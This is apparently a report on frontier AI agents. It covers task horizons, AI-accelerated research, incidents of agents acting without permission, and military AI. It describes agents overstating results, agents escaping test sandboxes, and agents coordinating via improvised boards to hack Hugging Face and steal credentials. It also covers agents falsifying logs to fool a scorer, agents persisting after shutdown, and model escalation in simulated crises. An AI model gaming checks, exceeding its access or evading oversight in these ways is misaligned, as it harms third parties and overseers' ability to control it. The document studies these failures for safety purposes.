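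A 16-minute horizon is also hard to reconcile with the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent does acceptable work on 41 percent of projects that take people days. Freelance clients usually have to write down what they want and supply the files, whereas a researcher's request to an agent may assume a lot of background. It seems that a job's length can matter less than how completely it is specified, in which case no single horizon describes real work.

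In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's article to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from exponential benchmark trends. Naam's article is a persuasive warning against reading a 30-hour benchmark horizon as a week of dependable work. It is weaker as evidence that progress in real work is slow, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled in seven months.

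### Agents as independent researchers

Research is a demanding kind of messy work, because nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task, but they already knew of the method.

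*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an existing study but can't look up the answer.

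The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They responded to criticism in their own automated reviews by adding caveats instead of trying something else. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

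Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample and that the reviewers, who knew an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach. The unspent money and ignored instructions are harder to attribute to bias because they appear in the agents' logs. But a commenter pointed out that keeping to a budget and deciding when to stop depend on the harness as well as the model, so a better harness might fix some of these failures without a new model.

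Agents can also do real research while costing more than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's July 2026 test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1 percent of speed cost about $2,500 in human work, and it let agents spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, at between $0 and $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. The contest had been running for two years, so the easy improvements were gone, and stronger models have come out since the test.

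### How much AI speeds up AI research

Agents that can't do research alone may still make researchers faster. When AI systems speed up AI progress by doing part of the research, which is called AI R&D acceleration, any judgement that AI cannot do something yet becomes outdated sooner.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, which would cut a 24-month margin to between 8 and 18 months.

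METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment. It interviewed about 15 staff members and saw the scores of unreleased models, according to extracts from its report published by the blog thezvi. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right and the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

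Anthropic had the right to redact the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team disagreed on some points, and that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

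METR noted that its figure could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an anonymous forum user analysed the public part of the data and found that it fits quite well with a single jump from the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This would still be a large acceleration, but part of the year's gain would have come from a one-time increase in model size.

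The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation. As Naam summarizes their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI remains an open question. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute Imas and Garicano, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The two explanations may also overlap, since an economist would count researchers' use of AI as higher spending, while METR would count it as AI doing research. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days.

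Imas and Garicano's account implies that a company already at the frontier would accelerate less. The available figures for OpenAI loosely fit this. The Russian report puts OpenAI's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index, only 17 percent above Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Separately, METR found a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that this has an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, it gained the benefits of two years of human research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

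Researchers' own impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

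Even an accurate twelvefold gain would be compatible with a much smaller one for the company. Kirgis and colleagues refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Making 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast doubles the overall pace, but making half of it 100 times as fast doesn't quite double it, because the other half still takes as long as before. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader applied the same reasoning to code. If coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would at most double the amount of useful code. When a company's code output grows much more than that, much of the new code is probably for ideas that nobody would have bothered to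 test before.

OpenAI's records show that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organization, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For the newer model, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights.

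It is uncertain how long people will remain the slow part of the process. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Evaluators also have to allow for models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a margin measured from the best public model may already be smaller than it appears.

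### The work a rogue agent would face

A hidden copy of the freight company's agent would face a lot of messy work with nobody to step in when something went wrong, so OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks probably overstate how well a similar agent would do alone. A rogue agent would also need the judgement to make limited money last, notice when a plan was failing and switch to a better one, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in the research experiments did all three badly. If the agent misunderstood why a hosting firm had closed its account, as GPT-6 Astra misunderstood its own token limit, it might repeat the mistake until it had no accounts left.

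Keeping a copy running is closer to what agents do well. Monitoring a training run and answering technical questions are at the top of OpenAI's table, and staff there report that agents excel at fixing problems in the company's research infrastructure. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are relevant to whether an agent could earn money, since it could sell acceptable freelance work. But the index doesn't test whether an agent can find clients or get paid under a false identity, so much of Segerie's test of earning a dollar an hour remains unmeasured.

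A rogue agent would also have some advantages over an office worker. It could choose the work it did best, whereas OpenAI's averages cover whatever researchers happened to delegate. And it would not have to meet an employer's standards. Epoch AI would send back a cluttered chart, but a hosting firm would only require the agent to pay its bill.

Some people doubt that rogue replication matters much, partly because they expect rogue agents to fall behind the leading laboratories. The research records support that expectation. Agents have so far done poorly at improving AI by themselves, while researchers who work with them have sped up, and a rogue agent would not have such researchers to work with.

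## Incidents in which AI agents acted without permission

Tests and work records describe what agents do when asked. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had done things nobody asked for, including breaking into other companies' computers. The July attack on Hugging Face is the largest and best documented case.

### The Hugging Face breach: setting and safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task an agent has to exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for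 days. Agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code, models and data. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI relied mainly on isolating the agents. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no permitted contact with the other agents. Most other safeguards were missing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents lacked the instructions and review systems of the company's public products, and that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these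 tests.

The isolation had already failed once, during training in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal OpenAI service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Some were probably impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended weakness. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of the unsolved tasks posted a request for help on a message board it had improvised. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

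The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents running out of budget volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Evaluators who test agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what many can do together.

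The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used an account at a third company, which OpenAI does not name.

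Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so each agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had already calculated.

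### Why they did it

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in obtaining credentials or computing infrastructure more generally. Twenty-one mentioned helping their peers. The categories overlap, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail.

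The 66 agents with a general interest in access are the most relevant to loss of control. Access is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek it without a specific plan for using it. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. This is a mild form of the behaviour that people who worry about AI takeover expect from more capable systems. Here the agents were still only trying to get a good score on a test.

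Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

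Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 percent), always in small and obvious experiments, and could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, which is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions. But people who investigate incidents rely on the same records, so falsifications meant for the scorer could also mislead them.

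### How long it took OpenAI to notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarms were unaware of the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
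| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken it over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

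OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to realize that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had detected the attack, ended it and published a notice about it. OpenAI made the discovery after a July 19 alert about a separate attack, in which agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It might have taken longer to notice if the agents had not attacked its network, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

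The delay had more to do with how OpenAI was organized than with any skill the AI had at hiding. Staff knew about the message board on June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI now calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the calculation, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

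OpenAI also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and harness of its public products. If the same reduction had applied in July, the attack would have involved about seven agents instead of 700. The number might have been even lower, because most agents joined an attack that others had begun. But individual agents made the most important discoveries, and all the others could use anything they posted.

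OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that it was responsible for the intrusion and reported no effect on its customers' data. It locked away the research model and stopped all use of it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

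### How reliable the published accounts are

OpenAI chose the dates that the METR and Redwood researchers could investigate. Those dates excluded most of what happened during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The company could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 percent of the agents' logs. METR attributes gaps of about that size partly to resets of the agents' virtual machines.

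The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The basic facts of the attack are still well supported, because Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's investigation agree on them. The findings about motives and concealment are less certain, because they depend on an AI system's interpretation of other AI systems' reasoning.

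### Breaches at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to the office of US Rep. Lieu. By September the number had risen to four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) says the company told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

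OpenAI's agents escaped through their own ability, but Claude did not have to break out of anything because Anthropic had accidentally given it the opportunity to attack real systems. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it discovered the first three only by going back through old tests, so at least one breach probably went unnoticed for months.

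Other organisations have reported similar behaviour. AISI published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests, and METR cites it when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Meta confirmed a breach of this kind, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed one too, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

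OpenAI's agents also used public websites without permission. On DseWiki, a German-language wiki, they shared answers and ways around restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that they used more than ten other sites in the same way. These included a high school chemistry wiki and the personal pages of Polish technology workers, according to TechSpot, which describes the activity as closer to spam than hacking. OpenAI said that the wiki activity was separate from the July breach and that its wider review had found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

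Apart from the wiki posts, all of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the developer tells the agent to hack something and often removes the filters that would stop it. An agent with hacking tools and a hacking goal is much more likely to attack the wrong target than one that books freight. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that such tests are dangerous, but weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary jobs.

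### When people direct the attack

In September 2025 attackers used Claude for an espionage campaign. The security-training organisation SANS says they built a framework that let Claude carry out multi-stage operations with little human involvement, and calls the campaign the first confirmed case in which AI agents did most of a cyberattack by themselves. Humans chose the goal of this campaign, whereas no human wanted the attack at Hugging Face.

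An attack by a criminal using an AI model may look the same to the victim as one by an agent acting without permission, and Hugging Face could not tell at first who was behind the attack it suffered. But the two call for different precautions. An AI company can fight misuse by watching for suspicious customers and closing their accounts. These measures don't address agents that exceed their instructions during the company's own tests, where the remedies are stronger isolation, closer monitoring and better training. The inability argument also applies differently to the two cases. A criminal supplies the bad intention, so once a model is capable enough, only safeguards prevent the harm. When an agent acts without direction, the risk also depends on its own propensities.

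The July breach is still evidence about misuse. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build groups of cooperating agents that are more sophisticated than its own were. An attacker would also give the agents a worthwhile goal, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days looking for information about a check that did not exist.

### A warning shot, or the wrong story

OpenAI calls the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". One reason to take her view seriously is that these agents wrote their plans in plain language and made little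 effort to hide them from people, which more capable agents may not do.

In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls the headlines about machines going rogue the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Much of OpenAI's own report supports focusing on the company rather than the agents, which on this view did roughly what their training had taught them to do. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and very large budgets, ran them without its usual monitoring, and restarted the tests after an internal break-in. It also found that its training had rewarded cheating and that complex forms of cheating had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

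Even with this explanation, the breach is worrying, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in real, defended systems and exploited them without direction. Companies will also keep making mistakes, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests illustrate. An argument that agents are safe must therefore either hold when staff are careless or include a reason to expect that they won't be. The word "rogue" adds little to the dispute, because agents that are only trying to pass a test can do as much damage as agents with goals of their own.

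On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI (written version: *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he told the senators agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. He also warned that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work.

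Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. That rule would apply whether or not the agents had gone rogue, because it depends on who built the system, not why it misbehaved. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, and that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI the day before the hearing. The group asked a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

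### From single cases to a rate

METR has collected 44 cases in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases show that such behaviour isn't confined to one company or a single week. They don't show how common it is, because nobody has published how many agent runs they came from. The count also depends on how hard companies look, since a company that never searches will report no cases. Anthropic found its cases when it searched its old tests.

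The July breach is one incident in such a count, though 700 agents took part. It is also one of the few incidents for which we can estimate a rough rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 percent of them. But that figure applies to an unusually persistent model that was given hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and ran without the usual safeguards, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the freight company's agent.

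In the published accounts of these breaches, the agents were trying to complete a task or cheat on it. None describes an agent that sought lasting power for its own sake. This is evidence that current models don't tend to seek power in this way, but it is limited because a rare tendency could easily be absent from a few dozen cases. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

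The breach is a poor test of whether a rogue deployment could last, because none of the agents had to earn money or set up a copy of its model elsewhere. They ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, so each stopped when its run ended. The breach is consistent with METR's conclusion, restated in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. It doesn't meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI regained control with manageable effort and losses once it tried.

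Some of the group's work outlasted the agents that began it. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6, and agents had built a new one by July 8. The research model had trained while the first board existed, which probably made its agents more likely to build another. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who switches off a misbehaving agent therefore also has to find whatever it left in the system and whatever later models have learned from it. A company can also have difficulty finding every copy of its own model. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

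## Military AI: weapons in use and simulated crises

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which acted without permission, military AI systems carry out parts of an attack with their commanders' permission. The danger depends on how many parts commanders delegate. AI weapons and AI military advice can do great harm even when every system follows its orders, though some analysts argue that a rogue AI would need a position in the military to be a grave threat.

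### Four functions of an attack

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of "autonomous weapon". Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says people routinely confuse weapons that need an operator to choose the target with weapons that don't.

The US Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action once someone has activated it.

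These labels describe whole weapons, but software often performs one function of an attack and leaves the others to people.

| Function | What the software does | Examples in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Steers the weapon to an area | Cruise missiles and many drones |
| Target recognition | Marks likely vehicles, launchers or people in images | Targeting software whose suggestions a person reviews |
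| Target selection | Decides which object to attack | Ships' guns that defend against incoming missiles; munitions that home in on radar signals |
| Attack | Steers into the target or fires | Homing missiles; drones in Ukraine, after a pilot has chosen the target |

Target selection is the most contested function, yet it doesn't require advanced AI. A landmine in effect selects whoever steps on it, and ships' defensive guns have been able to fire automatically for decades. Those guns work because few things other than missiles approach a warship that fast. Better AI could extend automatic selection to places where soldiers, civilians and vehicles of all kinds mix, which makes mistakes much more likely.

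### What the battlefield evidence covers

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. On some drones, the pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software then tracks that shape and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after the link fails. Steering towards a chosen target over the last stretch of the flight takes far less ability than finding a target and judging whether it is lawful to attack. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, so a person stays in control until impact.

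The public evidence on how well the tracking works is poor. Most success rates come from the companies that sell the software or the armed forces that use it, and an army that posts videos of hits has little reason to post misses. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. That figure includes drones that a person steers all the way, so it doesn't show how much autonomy contributes.

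Targeting software is even harder to assess. It sifts images, intercepted signals and other data to suggest what to strike. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that US technology companies quietly helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon. The number of civilians killed also soared, which raised fears that the tools had contributed. They may have, but a death toll alone doesn't show whether the cause was a wrong suggestion by the software, bad intelligence, a hurried review, or a commander's willingness to accept civilian deaths. Investigators would need the software's suggestions, the reviewers' decisions and the results of the strikes to tell these apart, and armed forces rarely release any of them.

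The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Outsiders have no way to check this account of the Pentagon's own conduct. The same report mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. It doesn't attribute the strike to AI, and the case reveals little about military AI unless investigators establish what part software played.

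### What a larger autonomous force would need

A drone that finishes one attack is a long way from a force that fights a campaign by itself. To fight lawfully, such a force would have to tell military targets from everything else. Let p be the share of objects in an area that are military targets, s the share of those targets that the weapon recognizes, and f the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets. If the weapon attacks everything it takes for a target, the share of its attacks that are correct is

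s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose a weapon recognizes 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of civilian ones for military. Near the front, where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it attacks 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so 98 percent of its attacks are correct. In a town where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it attacks 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. To be correct in 95 percent of its attacks there, it could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand for military.

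The weapon is equally capable in both places, but whether it is reliable enough depends on where a commander sends it. An accuracy figure from a test range therefore means little without a description of where the army will use the weapon. Once opponents know what the software detects, they can also adapt by disguising their vehicles, which lowers s, or by putting out decoys, which waste attacks.

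Autonomous weapons also have trouble coordinating, because the jamming that makes autonomy attractive cuts the links between them. If ten drones each choose one of ten vehicles at random, they will attack only 6.5 different vehicles on average. A commander can avoid this by giving each drone its own sector before launch, but the sectors may no longer match the vehicles' positions once the vehicles move. OpenAI's agents coordinated impressively in July, but they did so through a shared message board.

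The weapons would also need authority from their commanders to start attacks, choose among targets and carry on when circumstances change.

### How the Pentagon judges reliability

Directive 3000.09 sets no general accuracy threshold for weapons. It requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted by AP. The rest is largely about process, including testing and review by senior officials. The 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense reports that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

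"Appropriate" is vague for a good reason, since a weapon that needs close supervision in a town may need little at sea. But the vagueness also leaves outsiders without a standard for showing that a weapon falls short.

In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. A yearly review is sensible because progress is fast and judgements about these systems can go out of date.

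CSIS also discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would matter most for targeting software. If the software only suggests targets and a crewed aircraft drops the bomb, no single machine looks like an autonomous weapon, even if the crew never questions a suggestion.

### Anthropic's "not yet" and the government's reply

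In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that such weapons would need proper guardrails, "which don't exist today" (quoted in NOTUS, *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). Anthropic had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its model Claude, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons.

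Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to fully autonomous weapons would therefore no longer apply if the systems improved enough.

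The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut the company out of military contracts. The government made its own argument about reliability in court. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges on the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

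The government had some evidence for this. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Both accounts can be true because a model may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to either exception.

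Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that a system would "fail to engage" when ordered to. Designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. If the weapon in the town holds fire whenever a vehicle's identity is uncertain, it will hit fewer civilian vehicles but let more military ones escape. More capable AI can reduce both errors, but somebody still has to decide how many missed targets to accept to avoid attacking one civilian vehicle.

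The Pentagon also objected to who was making that decision, an objection that would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court thought Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through how it trained the model. After the ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

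The courts have not settled whether frontier models are reliable enough for weapons. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. As Steptoe explains, the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

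Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

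### Models in simulated crises

Researchers study the danger of advice that escalates a crisis mostly by giving language models a part in an invented one.

In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of invented nations. Another model generated the consequences of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

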